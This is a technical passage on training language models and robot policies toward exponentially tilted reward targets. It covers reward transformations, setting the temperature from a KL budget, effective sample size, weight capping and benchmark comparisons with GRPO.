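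To fix this, they replace the score r with log σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the score of the reference response and σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. At β = 1, exponentiating gives σ(r − r₀), the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. The two responses then have weights of 0.99 and 0.999, a ratio of 1.01. Well below the reference score, the transformed score rises almost one point for each point of r, so improving a poor response is rewarded almost as much as before. Above the reference score, the transformed score levels off. This is the previous section's correction for a classifier's log-odds, adapted to scores that only have meaning relative to one another.

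For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set r₀ for each prompt at the estimated 85th percentile of the original model's scores. They trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues with ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement learning. When models with similar KL divergences were compared, the transformed scores gave higher win rates at every level of divergence, according to two separate judge models. Subtracting r₀ without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the shift rule predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid with r₀ = 0 for every prompt did worse than using the raw scores, presumably because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary.

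The transformation also helps when a developer adds up several scores. Suppose people prefer response A to the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and prefer response B 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw scores have the same total for both responses, because the odds multiply to about 81 in each case (9 × 9 and 0.82 × 99), so the tilt doesn't favour either. With transformed scores, the weights are 0.9 × 0.9 for A and 0.45 × 0.99 for B, so A's weight is 1.8 times B's. These products are the probabilities of being good on both counts if the two judgements are independent given the prompt and response.

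Matrenok and colleagues go further and discard the gaps. They replace each reward by its quantile, meaning the share of the reference policy's outputs for that prompt that score no higher. If scores rarely tie, the quantiles of the reference outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reward model or the prompt. The normaliser then has an exact formula:

$$Z = \int_0^1 \exp(u/\beta)\,du = \beta\left(\exp(1/\beta) - 1\right)$$

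QRPO requires Z because it trains the model by regression, and the regression target contains log Z. With raw rewards, Z would have to be estimated. The QRPO paper calculates that for normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, a usable estimate at β = 0.1 takes about 10⁴⁰ samples.

Using quantiles as rewards also limits how much more likely any output can become. When β is small, the limit is about 1/β times the output's original probability, or ten times at β = 0.1. Best-of-n has a similar limit of n times. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the quantile u, the weight is u to the power 1/β, which is exactly how best-of-n reweights outputs when n = 1/β + 1. Matrenok and colleagues interpret their target as an approximation to the best-of-n policy.

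The table applies these transformations to the four-response example, with r₀ = 1, the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores.

| Score in the exponent | Values for responses 1, 2, 3, 4 | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 0.32, 0.31, 0.13, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0, 1.00 |
| Log-sigmoid | −1.31, −0.69, −0.31, −0.05 | 0.53, 0.36, 0.08, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.03, 0.21, 0.76 |
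| Quantile | 0.70, 0.95, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.64, 0.30, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.15, 0.65, 0.16, 0.04 |

At β = 0.1, the best response gets all the probability with raw scores but only 4% with quantiles, because quantiles place it only one percentile above the next response. Using quantiles limits the damage if its high score is a mistake, but loses a lot if the score is right. The rows also show that β isn't comparable between transformations. Wang and colleagues needed a smaller KL penalty with transformed scores to reach the same divergence.

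In practice, developers must estimate quantiles from samples. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference outputs per prompt. They used only one on a dataset whose training replies came from a stronger model. The estimated quantile can then only be 0 or 1, so the reward becomes pass/fail, with a pass for any output that scores at least as high as the reference output. On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%. DPO, a popular method that learns from pairs of outputs, raised it to 30.2%. The two methods differ in more than the quantile step, so this comparison doesn't show how much that step contributed.

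In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same quantity, the calibrated reward, which is the probability that an output beats a random reference output, with ties counting half. They scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between score and rank varied by prompt. So the same gap in raw score can separate typical responses from excellent ones on one prompt but correspond to only a small difference in rank on another.

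The calibrated reward is estimated from 100 reference samples per prompt. With 95% probability, the error bound guarantees that no estimate is off by more than about 0.14. An error that large would change a weight by a factor of almost four at β = 0.1.

They also prove that the right transformation depends on how the developer will use the model. If the model will return single samples and the goal is to beat the reference policy as often as possible, the calibrated reward u needs no further change. If the developer plans to run best-of-4 on the trained model, exp(10u) is a better reward, so the weight becomes the exponential of an exponential. This concentrates the tilt on the top few percent of replies, which suits best-of-4 because only the best draw counts. To defend against an attacker who tries several times and keeps the worst reply, they use −exp(−10u), which mainly penalises replies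 at the bottom of the range.

With these rewards, the reported win rates are higher than the best competing method's by up to 3% for best-of-4 on helpfulness, up to 8% for best-of-4 on summarisation and up to 5% for worst-of-4 on harmlessness. The judge was a larger PaLM 2 model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time.

### Setting β from a KL budget

Deciding how far the policy should move may be easier than guessing a temperature. Peters and colleagues derived β from a cap ε on the KL divergence. Abdolmaleki and colleagues did the same because the reward and the KL penalty have no common scale, which makes a fixed penalty hard to choose.

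The calculation starts from a result in the previous section. At any β, no policy can have an average reward minus β times its KL divergence that exceeds β log Z. A policy whose divergence is at most ε therefore has an average reward of at most

$$g(\beta) = \beta\varepsilon + \beta\log Z(\beta)$$

Every β gives a valid upper limit on the average reward, and we want the lowest one. The slope of g is ε minus the KL divergence of the tilted policy from the reference policy. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the tilted policy uses the whole budget. Its average reward then equals the limit, so no policy within the budget can do better. The function g is the dual function of the capped problem. It is convex, so a simple one-dimensional search finds the minimum.

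In the four-response example with ε = 2, g is 2.80 at β = 1 and 2.77 at β = 0.5. It reaches its minimum of 2.59 at β = 0.71. At that temperature, the tilted policy has an average reward of 2.59 and produces the best response 53% of the time.

With real data, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose ε, draw M outputs per prompt from the reference policy, and score them.
2. For a trial value of β, estimate each prompt's Z as the average of exp(r/β) over its M outputs, the estimate that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives.
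3. Average log Z over the prompts and compute g(β).
4. Repeat with other values of β until g stops falling, and use the value at the minimum for the weights.

The divergence budget ε has to be small enough for the sample to reach. Reweighting M outputs can't produce a divergence from equal weights above log M, which is 2.08 for eight outputs. If k outputs tie for the highest score, as passing outputs do, the limit is log(M/k). When ε is above the average limit, the search drives β towards zero and puts all the weight on the top-scoring outputs.

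If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the search isn't needed. Then log Z = m/β + s²/(2β²), so

$$g(\beta) = \beta\varepsilon + m + \frac{s^2}{2\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}$$

The tilted rewards are also normal, with the same spread and a mean higher by s²/β. The KL divergence is s²/(2β²). With s = 1 and a KL budget of 2, β is 0.5 and the average reward rises by 2. A budget of 8 gives β = 0.25 and a rise of 4, so doubling the gain requires four times the divergence. If all the rewards double and the budget is fixed, s and β both double and the target stays the same.

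In this case the gain is s√(2ε), which grows with the square root of the divergence. Korbak and colleagues said their Bayesian account of training doesn't yet explain this pattern. The formula describes the best possible policy at each divergence, so it suggests what happens during training but doesn't prove it.

The formula is also a quick check on a proposed temperature. At β = 0.1 and s = 1, the divergence is 50 and the target's average reward is ten standard deviations above the reference policy's. Fewer than one reference output in 10²³ would score that high, so we could not learn what such outputs look like by sampling. With quantile rewards, the same β gives a divergence of only 1.3, according to Balashankar and colleagues' general formula. This value is the same for every prompt and reward model if scores don't tie.

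When many prompts share one β, those with widely spread rewards use most of the KL budget. Take two prompts whose rewards are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and an average budget of 2. The shared β is 1.12, and the KL divergences are 0.4 and 3.6. Giving each prompt its own β would make both divergences 2. Standardising each prompt's scores and using β = 0.5 has the same effect, so for roughly normal scores, standardising gives every prompt about the same KL budget. That is sensible if the spreads differ only because the scorer is inconsistent. If a prompt's rewards are more spread out because it has more room for improvement, a shared β gives it more of the budget.

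Robotics papers differ in where the formula averages over situations, which correspond to prompts here, so developers who copy it should check which version they have. Abdolmaleki and colleagues average exp(r/β) over the actions in each situation, take the logarithm, and then average over situations. Peters and colleagues, and later *V-MPO* (2019), average exp(r/β) over situations and actions together and take one logarithm, because they limit the divergence of the joint distribution. Suppose one prompt's replies all score 0 and another's all score 10. Neither prompt has a better reply to favor, but the joint version treats the gap of 10 as room for improvement. *V-MPO* puts advantages in the exponent, which removes most such differences. Raw reward-model scores would keep them, because they include an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

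The developer still has to choose ε. Peters and colleagues advise that the right value depends on the problem and the number of samples, and that too large a value can destroy the policy. But a good ε may carry over to other tasks more easily than a good temperature. *SPO* (2024), which combines search with exponential weights, found one ε that worked in every environment it covered. Developers can also try several temperatures and measure the results, as Chidambaram and colleagues did with recommenders, but this requires a measure of success other than the reward in the exponent.

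## Computing the weights from a finite sample

The temperature β defines a target distribution, but training can approach it only through the outputs sampled from the reference policy. As β falls, the weight concentrates on fewer of those outputs. In the earlier example, the three replies have weights of 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6, so training on them is closer to training on one reply than on three.

### Effective sample size

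The effective sample size measures this. For weights w₁ to w_N, it is

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is N_eff = (Σw)²/Σw². It equals N when the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest combined. For the three replies, it is 64.7²/3,043, or about 1.4. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If each sample has independent noise with variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ²/N_eff, the same as a plain average of N_eff samples.

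In a large sample, N_eff is about N times the square of the average weight, divided by the average squared weight. For rewards that follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, both averages have exact formulas:

$$\mathbb{E}[w] = \exp\left(\frac{m}{\beta} + \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[w^2] = \exp\left(\frac{2m}{\beta} + \frac{2s^2}{\beta^2}\right)$$

Squaring the first and dividing by the second leaves

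$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} \approx N\exp\left(-\frac{s^2}{\beta^2}\right)$$

With 1,000 samples and s = 1, the effective sample size is about 368 at β = 1 and 18 at β = 0.5. The KL divergence of the target from the reference policy is s²/(2β²) here, so each extra unit of divergence divides the effective sample size by e², or about 7.4. At a KL divergence of 3, the effective sample size is between two and three.

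The four-response example behaves similarly, although its rewards aren't normally distributed. Its responses have reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 4. A sample of 1,000 has an effective sample size of about 143 at β = 1 and 13 at β = 0.5, where most of the weight is on the roughly ten copies of the best response.

### When one sample takes over

At β = 0.25, the normal formula gives 0.0001 effective samples, which is impossible because N_eff can't be less than 1. The formula uses the average squared weight over all possible outputs, and most of that average comes from outputs with rewards near m + 2s²/β. At β = 0.5, this is four standard deviations above the mean, and only about one output in 32,000 scores that high. A batch of 1,000 usually contains no such output, so its weights are more even than the formula predicts.

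The table shows 1,000 normal rewards with s = 1. The third and fourth columns assume that each reward equals the expected value for its rank, so the highest is 3.24 above the mean and the second highest is 2.95 above it. Real batches vary a good deal around these figures.

| β | N_eff from the formula | N_eff from the batch | Share of the largest weight | Target's average reward above the mean | exp(KL) |
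|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 368 | 390 | 2% | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 50 | 9% | 2 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.0001 | 4 | 46% | 4 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 1.1 | 93% | 10 | 5 × 10²¹ |

At β = 0.5, it would be a mistake to read the batch's 50 as better news than the formula's 18. The batch figure is higher only because the batch lacks the rare, very large weights. At β = 0.1, even the best sample falls far short of the target's average reward, and the weighting simply picks the top scorer. (Whether the top scorer deserves its score is a separate problem.)

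The normaliser Z has the same weakness when a developer estimates it from the batch. Shu and colleagues estimate it as the average of exp(r/β) over the N samples for each prompt. Dividing by this estimate makes the weights add up to N, and since they are all positive, none can exceed N.

Suppose we draw eight responses in the four-response example at β = 0.5. The best response should have a weight of 86, but if it appears once in the sample, its estimated weight is just under 8. There is a 92% chance that it doesn't appear at all. For example, if the sample contains six copies of the first response and two of the second, the estimate of Z is 2.6, while the true value is 34.5. The second response then gets a weight of 2.8 instead of 0.21, so training raises its probability when it should lower it.

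Unnormalised weights avoid this bias, but they let a few prompts dominate the update when their batches happen to contain the best response. The batch with that response would have a total weight of about 3,000, and the one without it about 21. With estimated normalisers, every prompt counts equally, including those whose batches contain no responses worth learning from.

### How many samples a target needs

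Weighting samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another is called importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that it needs roughly exp(L) samples, where L is the KL divergence of the target from the sampler. Estimates are accurate with noticeably more samples than that, but with noticeably fewer, the estimate of Z will probably be wrong, and so will the estimates of some other quantities, even well-behaved ones.

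*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the full theorem is more precise than the single figure exp(L), because the margin around that figure depends on how much the logarithm of the weight varies under the target. For normal rewards, the logarithm's standard deviation is s/β. At β = 0.25 and s = 1, L is 8 and the standard deviation is 4, so the threshold is about 3,000 samples, give or take a factor of 50. Errors may also shrink slowly beyond the threshold. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) calculates that part of the error bound falls only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that part takes 16 times as many samples.

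The effective sample size suggests a much stricter requirement. At β = 0.25, getting one effective sample takes exp(16), or about 9 million, draws. *Beyond exponential tilting* explains that the effective sample size depends on the average squared weight, which a few huge weights can dominate, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which dampens them. The KL requirement, exp(L), is never the larger of the two, and the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. According to *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), accuracy over a broad class of quantities requires a sample on the scale of the weights' variance if that variance is finite, and on the scale of exp(L) if it is infinite. For a developer, exp(L) is best treated as a minimum.

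The minimum number of samples grows quickly with output length. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider 100 tosses of a fair coin, with a target in which each toss comes up heads 70% of the time. This is equivalent to giving each head a reward of 1 at β = 1.18. The divergence is 0.082 per toss, so the minimum is about 60 samples for 50 tosses, about 3,700 for 100, and 14 million for 200. Doubling the length squares the minimum. The same is true of rewards that add up over the steps of a long task, if the steps are independent.

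None of this tells a developer whether a particular batch was large enough, since computing L requires knowing the target. A common check is to estimate the variance of the result from the samples themselves. Chatterjee and Diaconis tried this on the 100 coin tosses with up to a million samples, and the estimated error stayed fairly small even when the actual error was large. They also proved that for any tolerance there is a sample size by which the check will almost certainly pass, whatever the problem. (The guaranteed size is astronomically large, so the result shows a flaw in the principle more than a practical failure rate.)

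An alternative check that has been proposed averages the largest weight's share of the total over repeated batches, and accepts the sample when this average is below some threshold, such as 1%. In the coin example, the share correctly stayed high while the sample was too small. But the check fails when half of the target's probability is on one output that the sampler rarely produces and all the other outputs have equal weights. Until the rare output turns up, every weight is the same, so the largest share is as low as it can be. This happens on hard problems with a pass/fail reward, because passing outputs are rare and all failing outputs have the same weight.

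### What the sample missed

Shu and colleagues calculate what a missing output costs. Suppose the stored samples contain only a set S of outputs, and the trained policy can produce nothing outside S. The best it can do is to copy the tilted policy within S, which means dividing each probability by π*(S), the total probability the tilted policy gives to S. Every output in S is then more likely than under the tilted policy by the same factor, 1/π*(S), so the KL divergence between the two is log(1/π*(S)). Multiplying by β gives the loss:

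$$\text{value lost} = \beta\log\frac{1}{\pi^*(S)}$$

In the four-response example, a batch that misses only the best response covers 75% of the target at β = 1 and loses 0.28. At β = 0.5 it covers 14% and loses 0.99, compared with 1.40 for leaving the model untrained. More training on the same batch can't recover this loss. The developer needs more samples, or fresh ones drawn from the improved policy after each round.

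The formula assumes that the policy produces nothing outside the stored set, which is a strong assumption. A neural network keeps some probability on outputs it never trained on, and a solution found for one problem may help it with a similar one. The probability of any exact 500-word reply is tiny, so a stored set of such replies covers almost none of the target. The formula then gives a huge loss even when training would work well. The result is more useful when applied to kinds of output, such as correct and incorrect answers, than to exact outputs. If a batch contains no correct answer, its weights give no information about what a correct answer to that prompt looks like.

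### A problem the model solves 1% of the time

With a pass/fail reward, a success has weight π*(pass)/p, where p is the reference policy's pass rate. Passes alone contribute p times the square of this weight to the average squared weight, so the average is at least π*(pass)²/p. Shu and colleagues conclude that a rare success that is nearly certain under the target can't be estimated from the reference policy with few samples. For p = 1%, a target that passes 90% of the time requires at least 81 samples for each effective sample.

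| β | Target pass rate | Effective samples out of 1,000 | Value lost if the batch has no pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 972 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 737 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 28 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 10 | 0.54 |

At β = 1, nearly all the samples contribute to the effective sample, but the target barely differs from the original model. At β = 0.1, the target almost always passes, and the effective sample is just the ten passes. The KL rule gives a similar answer at β = 0.1, since exp(L) is about 95, close to the 100 attempts needed on average for one success.

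Developers often draw far fewer than 100 samples per prompt. If the pass rate is 1%, eight samples have a 92% chance of containing no pass. When none pass, all eight weights are equal and the effective sample size is 8, the maximum, even though the model will train on eight wrong answers. A 95% chance of at least one pass requires 299 samples.

With estimated normalisers, training on many such small batches targets the output distribution of soft best-of-n, which draws one of n outputs with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Each batch contributes this distribution over its own n outputs, and averaging over batches gives the soft best-of-n distribution. Soft best-of-n uses the rule to select a reply instead of training on it. At β = 0.1 and n = 8, outputs from this distribution pass 7.7% of the time, roughly the chance that the batch contains a pass. With n = 100 they pass 63% of the time,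 compared with 99.6% for the intended target.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a general bound on this gap. The KL divergence of the tilted policy from the n-sample version is at most log(1 + V/n), where V is the variance of the weights divided by the square of their average. In the 1% case at β = 0.1, V is 98, so the bound is 0.68 with 100 samples and 0.09 with 1,000. For any rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is guaranteed to be at most ε if

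$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{\log(1 + 4n\varepsilon)}$$

To keep it below 0.1, β should be at least 0.70 with eight samples, 0.30 with 64 and 0.17 with 1,000. These are worst-case values, and a lower temperature would work for an easy prompt, but they are a reasonable starting point for a developer with a fixed sampling budget.

The number of samples can vary by prompt. To reduce the noise in the weights, Shu and colleagues suggest sampling each prompt in proportion to the standard deviation of exp(r/β), with a minimum large enough to make at least one pass likely. The standard deviation alone would give a prompt with a 50% pass rate about five times as many samples as one with a 1% pass rate. The minimum favors the harder prompt, which needs 299 samples for a 95% chance of at least one pass, compared with five for the easier prompt.

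### Capping the weights

Developers often clip the weights, replacing every weight above some cap c with c, to limit the influence of a few samples. All outputs with r above β log c then get the same weight, so the model can no longer learn which of them is best.

With a pass/fail reward coded as 1 and 0, capping the weights is equivalent to raising the temperature β. At β = 0.1, a cap of 100 on exp(r/β) reduces the weight of a pass from 22,026 to 100, as if β were 0.22. If the starting policy passes 1% of the time, the cap lowers the target pass rate from 99.6% to 50% and raises the effective sample size from 10 to 39 out of 1,000. The new target policy scores 0.20 lower than the uncapped tilted policy on the KL-regularised objective, and more data can't remove this loss because the cap changes the target itself.

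A cap also makes the zero point of the reward matter, because subtracting a constant from every reward changes which weights reach the cap. In the four-response example at β = 0.5, with a cap of 20:

| Weights for responses 1, 2, 3, 4 | Target probability of the best response | Effective samples out of 1,000 | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap: 1, 7.4, 54.6, 2,981 | 86% | 13 | 0 |
| Cap of 20: 1, 7.4, 20, 20 | 6% | 366 | 0.88 |
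| Subtract 2 from every reward, then cap at 20: 0.02, 0.14, 1, 20 | 70% | 20 | 0.05 |

The effective sample size is much higher in the middle row, but only because the weights barely distinguish the responses. This is a reason to subtract a baseline before capping the weights, and to check how many samples reach the cap.

In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) measured how concentrated capped weights are in practice. They trained simulated robots to reach goals from recorded data using advantage-weighted regression, Peng and colleagues' method, which weights each sample by exp(advantage/β). They capped the weights at 100, which at their default β of 1/3 affects any advantage above 1.54. They tried 64 combinations of β and learning rate for each of four advantage estimators on each of four tasks.

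The average effective sample size ranged from 13% to 60% of the batch, and the top 5% of samples held between 10% and 56% of the weight. Concentration of weight didn't predict failure. The most concentrated combination of method and task had an effective sample size of 13%, and its best setting succeeded 87% of the time, the highest rate on that task. The method was a version of implicit Q-learning, which estimates action values using only actions in the data. On one maze task, lower effective sample sizes correlated with higher returns for another method (−0.86), but there was almost no relationship for the other three. These are only correlations, but they suggest that when the effective sample size is low, the dominant samples should be examined before deciding that the temperature is wrong.

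### The case against exponential weights in offline control

The best-known criticism of exponential weighting comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded actions. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, asked whether such systems fail because they estimate the value of actions badly or because they make poor use of good estimates. They compared three ways of turning the same estimates into a policy:

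- advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions with exponential weights;
- DDPG+BC, which follows the slope of the value estimate towards better actions, with an imitation term to keep the policy near the data;
- a method that samples several actions from an imitation policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

Park and colleagues did 15,488 runs in total across eight simulated environments, separately varying the amount of data for the value estimates and for the policy, and repeating everything with eight random seeds. They tuned the temperature, or its equivalent, separately in each case. DDPG+BC matched or beat exponential weighting in 15 of 16 settings.

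Many of the differences were modest, such as 86 against 80 on a kitchen task. The largest were on data from robots that had explored without a goal. On one walking task the scores were 191 and 99. Exponential weighting still did poorly there when Park and colleagues lowered β to 0.01. It also improved less with more data for the value estimates than with more data for the policy, which suggests that it wasn't making full use of the estimates.

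Park and colleagues give three possible reasons. First, the effective sample is small. A recorded action with weight e¹⁰ counts as much as 2,981 actions with weight e², so the policy can overfit to a few examples. On the smallest maze dataset, with β = 1/3, the policy's held-out loss showed severe overfitting. Second, weighted imitation can only average recorded actions, while DDPG+BC can move beyond them. Third, all the weights are positive, so a flexible network with little data can memorise every recorded action, good or bad, and the method reverts to plain imitation.

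The experiment doesn't separate these reasons. The inability to move beyond recorded actions seems the more likely explanation for the walking result, because data from aimless exploration contain few good actions to copy, and reweighting can't add more. Park and colleagues nevertheless advised against value-weighted imitation in general and recommended always using methods like DDPG+BC.

Later robotics papers mostly agree. *OGPO* (2026) reports that exponential advantage weights gave more modest updates than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, and were suboptimal when the robot kept collecting new data. It also reports that β needed tuning for each task. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), a robot trained with advantage-weighted regression folded T-shirts and shorts with a reasonable success rate, but much more slowly than with the paper's own method.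 PPO also performed much worse than that method, so the exponential weights weren't the only reason for the gap.

This evidence may not apply to language models, because all of these comparisons involve robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as joint movements. DDPG+BC improves an action by changing it slightly in the direction of higher estimated value, which can't be done with a word. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their advice might not apply directly when actions are discrete. The problem of a small effective sample still applies, though, because the effective sample size depends only on the weights.

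## Fitting the policy and repeating the round

Once the samples are weighted, the rest of the training round is supervised fine-tuning. The optimiser goes through the samples, usually several times, and makes each one more likely in proportion to its weight. A better fit brings the model closer to the tilted policy. The developer can then stop, or draw new samples from the trained model and repeat the round, which changes the tilted policy.

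### Two directions of the same divergence

Maximising the weighted likelihood minimises KL(π* ‖ π_θ), the forward divergence from the target to the model. This divergence averages over the target's outputs, so it becomes large if the model rarely produces something the target often produces. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π_θ ‖ π*), which averages over the model's outputs and becomes large if the model often produces something the target avoids.

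The difference matters only when the model can't represent the tilted policy. Suppose a robot has to get round an obstacle in two steps. Going left twice or right twice earns 1, and switching sides earns 0 because the robot hits the obstacle. The reference policy picks each step at random, so it takes each of the four routes 25% of the time. At β = 0.2, the tilted policy takes each of the two safe routes 49.7% of the time and hits the obstacle less than 1% of the time.

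Now suppose the model has no memory, so it must use the same probability of going left at both steps. Half of the target's steps go left, so maximising weighted likelihood sets this probability to one half. This gives back the reference policy, which hits the obstacle half the time, even with unlimited samples and correct weights. Reinforcement learning on the same objective produces a policy that goes left (or right) with probability 0.993 and avoids the obstacle 98.6% of the time. This policy's value on the KL-regularised objective is 0.73, compared with 0.50 for the weighted fit and 0.86 for the tilted policy.

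A language model conditions on the words it has already written, so it could easily learn this task. But it shares its parameters among thousands of prompts, and developers often train only a small set of added parameters, so a perfect fit isn't guaranteed. Shu and colleagues derive a bound for models that are already close to the target. If the ratio of the target's probability to the model's is within 10% of 1 for every output, the reverse divergence is at most 1.14 times the forward one. The factor is about 2 if the ratios are within 30%, and 11 if they are within 50%. With a pass/fail reward at β = 0.1, the ratio for an untrained model could be in the thousands, and the bound then gives no guarantee. A developer should therefore measure the trained model's reward and KL divergence directly instead of relying on a low training loss.

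Spreading over all the good outputs can also be useful. Ma and colleagues trained robot policies to match an exponential target using the forward divergence, and compared them with policies trained to maximise reward. The matched policies' success rate exceeded that of the strongest baselines by an average of 8.0 percentage points on tasks held out from training, and by 4.8 points in new scenes. They attribute this to reward maximisation leaving the robot with only one way of doing a task, which fails if something blocks it. The two kinds of training differ in their targets as well as in the direction of the divergence, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the direction.

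### How bad samples lose probability

Exponential weights are always positive, so a bad sample loses probability only when better ones take it away. This works well if the batch contains every possible reply, but a language model can write far more replies than a batch can hold, and it gives each long one a tiny probability. If a batch contains the three replies from the first section, which have 4%, 11% and 84% of the weight at β = 1, even the worst of them usually becomes more likely, while replies outside the batch become less likely. The better replies take probability away from the worst one only over many batches.

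Ma and colleagues avoid this by normalising the model's probabilities within the sampled group before comparing them with the target. If the model assigns equal probability to the three replies, each has a third of the group's total. The loss then lowers the probabilities of the first two, with strengths of 0.29 and 0.22, and raises that of the third with a strength of 0.51. These strengths are the differences between the target shares and the model's shares, so they shrink to zero as the model's shares approach the target. However, the target is proportional to exp(r/β) alone, with no reference policy, which is equivalent to assuming a uniform one. The loss therefore makes rare high-scoring outputs too likely, as removing duplicates did in the earlier example.

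A squared loss can lower bad samples and keep the reference policy. At the tilted policy, log(π/π_ref) equals r/β − log Z for every output, so we can train the model to satisfy this equation:

$$L(\theta,\phi) = \left(\log Z_\phi(x) + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

This loss is a form of trajectory balance, which comes from work on GFlowNets, models trained to sample outputs in proportion to their reward. Z_φ estimates the normaliser and has its own parameters φ. *FlowRL* (2025) applies this idea to reasoning in language models and trains a second network to predict the normaliser from the prompt.

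In the four-response example at β = 1, the true log Z is 0.80. Before training, the log-ratio is zero for every response, so the expression in brackets is 0.80 minus the reward, or 0.80, −0.20, −1.20 and −3.20. Training therefore lowers the probability of the first response and raises the others, the best one most strongly. Once the model reaches the tilted policy, the expression is zero for every sample, so no batch moves the model. Under weighted likelihood, by contrast, the updates at the target cancel only on average, and a batch with an extra copy of the best response will move the model away again.

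The squared loss also has its minimum at the tilted policy whichever policy supplied the samples, provided they cover the possible outputs, so it needs no correction for the sampler. However, training requires the reference policy's probability for each sampled output, which weighted likelihood on reference samples does not need. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so squaring it can let a few long replies dominate a batch.

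*FlowRL* reported average improvements of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO on maths benchmarks. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a standard online method that draws several outputs for a prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Neither baseline fits the tilted policy by weighted likelihood, so these results don't show which loss reaches that policy more reliably.

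Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid learning Z in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* by subtracting the group average from both the rewards and the scaled log-ratios. This cancels log Z, which is the same for every output to a prompt. If the average gives every sample equal weight, the resulting loss is the variance loss that Tang and colleagues use for language models. Zhu and colleagues work on image generators, whose exact output probabilities require too much computation, so they estimate the log-ratio from how well the model and the reference each remove noise from an image.

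### The 2026 comparison on maths problems

Shu and colleagues ran the most direct test of exponential weights against other training methods for language models. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). A verifier checked the answers. In the table, "VAR" is Du and colleagues' method, and "Refit" weights samples from the original model by their raw reward. The last row weights samples from the original model by exp(r/β), divided by an estimate of Z for each prompt.

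| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Hours | MATH accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 87.72 | – | 55.80 | – |
| Fine-tuning on given solutions | 88.40 | 2.85 | 57.26 | 5.93 |
| VAR | 88.64 | 6.46 | 60.17 | 12.82 |
| Refit (raw-reward weights) | 89.23 | 6.96 | 58.36 | 14.31 |
| GRPO | 90.01 | 45.35 | 61.37 | 55.68 |
| Exponential weights | 90.67 | 6.79 | 61.96 | 13.79 |

Exponential weights scored highest on both benchmarks, beating GRPO by 0.66 points on GSM8K and 0.59 on MATH, but each score comes from a single training run. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, so the gap there is about nine problems, and another random seed could easily reverse it. Overall, exponential weights seem to have roughly matched GRPO.

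The lead over raw-reward weights is larger, at 1.44 points on GSM8K and 3.60 on MATH. Shu and colleagues attribute it to the different target, but the two methods also differ in how much weight they give each prompt. Suppose the original model solves one problem in all eight attempts and another in only one, and each pass earns a reward of 1. Raw weights total 8 for the first problem and 1 for the second, while dividing by the estimated Z makes both totals 8. The exponential run therefore put much more emphasis on problems that the model could solve only occasionally. That emphasis might have raised accuracy with any weights that favour passes. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary exponentiation and prompt normalisation separately. A run with raw rewards, rescaled so that every prompt with a pass had the same total, would show how much each contributed.

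Training with exponential weighting reportedly took 85% less time than GRPO on GSM8K and 75% less on MATH, with peak memory 31% and 18% lower. But the training times probably don't cover the same work. GRPO generates its samples during training, so its time must include them. Shu and colleagues describe their reductions as savings in optimisation time, and attribute them to moving sampling, scoring and normalisation out of the training loop. This suggests that the 6.79 and 13.79 hours exclude the time needed to generate and check the samples, although they don't say so outright. Exponential weighting would still save something, because it can reuse one set of samples for many passes, but the total saving is unknown. Shu and colleagues list hardware-adjusted cost figures among the measurements still needed.

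They also tested whether training on GSM8K damaged other abilities. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the exponentially weighted model lost 0.21 points, GRPO lost 0.53, and fine-tuning on given solutions lost 0.87. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, the losses were 0.25, 0.93 and 2.05, in the same order. Part of the difference may come from training on the model's own samples, which stay close to how it already writes. These results also come from single runs.

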